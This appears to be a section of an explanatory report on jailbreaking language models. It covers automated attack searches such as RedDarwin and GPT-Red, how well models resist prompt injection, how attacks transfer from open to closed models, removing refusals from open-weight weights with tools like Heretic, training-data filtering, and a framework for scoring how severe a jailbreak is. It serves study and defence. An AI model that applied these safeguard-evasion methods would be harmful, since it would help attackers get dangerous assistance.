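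RedDarwin could use a different attack for every request. StrongREJECT also covers many kinds of harm, whereas OpenAI's strictest classifiers concentrate on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A success in the RedDarwin test therefore does not necessarily mean that the attack got past them. An attacker seems to have a good chance of getting a single harmful answer from Sol. Getting sustained help with a cyberattack is much harder, although AISI's experts could still do it.

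Developers also use attacking models. OpenAI trained one called GPT-Red by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system improves through repeated contests, and reports that it is particularly good at finding prompt injections. The company needs new attacks because its models now resist most of the known ones. GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 64.9% of known injections hidden in data from connected services, while Sol resisted 100%. For web search and calls to other software, the share rose from 42.3% to 91.0%. These scores measure how well the training worked against known attacks, but an attacker with a model like GPT-Red would not be limited to those.

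### Transfer to closed models

An attacker would prefer to search for a prompt on an unmonitored model, then send the closed model only the finished version. RedDarwin gives some evidence that this can work. Its development models included the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in Sol's family. Ma and colleagues think weaknesses shared with Luna may partly explain the result on Sol.

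Gemini 3.8 Flash is a better test of transfer because it was not used in development. An improved version of TAP scored 91.5% on the development models and 80% on Gemini. Another program fell from 96.5% to 12%, and a third rose from 78% to 84%. An attacker therefore cannot rely on the best attack from one model, but an attacker with several good attacks will probably have one that works.

In these tests, procedures for writing prompts transferred between models, and some of the procedures adapted to the target's replies. RedDarwin does not use gradients or activations, so its results are not evidence that strings optimised using one model's internals work on another. GCG suffixes transferred to some commercial models in 2023, but suffixes optimised against activations have often failed to transfer even between small open-weight models. A reliable way to transfer such strings to current closed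 models would make white-box research much more useful to attackers.

White-box research can also help people attack closed models indirectly. An attacker who learns that long conversations or unusual alphabets weaken an open-weight model's refusal signal can try the same idea by hand on a closed model. But it would be difficult to tell from a successful prompt whether the research had helped, since users have been discovering such tricks without it since 2022.

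### Open-weight models with refusals removed

Open-weight models are easier to attack than closed ones because anyone who can run one can also edit its weights. Weight orthogonalisation permanently removes the refusal direction, and a free program called Heretic automates this kind of edit. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told The Indian Express that removing a model's safeguards had been "very complicated" a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. An outside classifier can't prevent this, because the person running the model can leave it out.

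Arditi and colleagues found that a model edited to remove its refusals keeps nearly all its general ability, so an attacker is limited mainly by how capable the original model was. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker who cannot break a closed model's safeguards could instead wait a few months for a comparable open model and remove its refusals.

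The main argument for restricting the release of capable open-weight models is that developers cannot fix safeguards, watch for misuse or close accounts for copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI can do all three for Sol, including fixing its classifiers after AISI breaks them.

There are also strong arguments for open release. Outside researchers needed open weights to find the refusal direction, trace what jailbreaks do inside a model and show that published defences could be broken. Organisations can run an open model on their own machines without sending confidential data to another company, and security teams can use one for legitimate work that a commercial service might block. OpenAI argues that current models are better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access helps defenders. OpenAI was defending the release of a closed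 model with safeguards, but its premise, if correct, also supports giving defenders open models.

Much of the disagreement is about how much an open release adds to what attackers can already do. Publishing a model's weights adds little if attackers can break a closed model of similar ability for $58, but much more if breaking the closed model takes experts a long time. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the risk that an open release adds, although they do not make the open model more dangerous.

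Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data would avoid the dispute in some fields, since there would be less for an attacker to unlock. O'Brien and colleagues got promising results with this in language models. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering also worked well in open-weight protein models and removed the intended knowledge selectively, but that fine-tuning might undo the effect. Filtering is harder to justify for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

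### Measuring the severity of a jailbreak

Attack success rate (ASR) does not measure how much harm the answers could do or how easy a jailbreak is to use. Suppose two jailbreaks each have an ASR of 80%. The first makes a model explain a well-known type of computer virus, and the user has to rewrite the prompt for every question. The second is a paragraph that anyone can paste in to make the model plan and carry out an entire intrusion. A company should fix the second one first.

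In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a framework for making such comparisons. It covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. As Kumari describes it, assessors score four factors:

- Capability gain is what the jailbreak allows the model to do that it otherwise would not.
- Capability scope is how broad or powerful that ability is.
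- Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- Ease of discovery is how easily other people could find and reproduce it.

Some recent tests already measure parts of this. OpenAI's CyberGym experiment bears on capability gain because it shows how much ability a model keeps under a jailbreak. The hours AISI needed and FAR.AI's cost estimates measure how hard a jailbreak is to find. This last factor can change even when the model does not, because a jailbreak that took experts a week to find becomes easy to reproduce once someone posts it online.

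The forum calls this version 1.0, plans to test it on different jailbreaks and has asked for public comments by 21 December 2026. Two assessors could easily disagree about how powerful an ability is, much as human annotators disagree about whether a reply is harmful. The forum's member companies also have an interest in how severe a jailbreak of their own models appears.

Older results will be hard to score. The poems by Bisconti and colleagues are easy to use and imitate, so they would score high on deployment and discovery. But their judges counted any compliant reply as unsafe, so the 62% success rate doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain from the answers.
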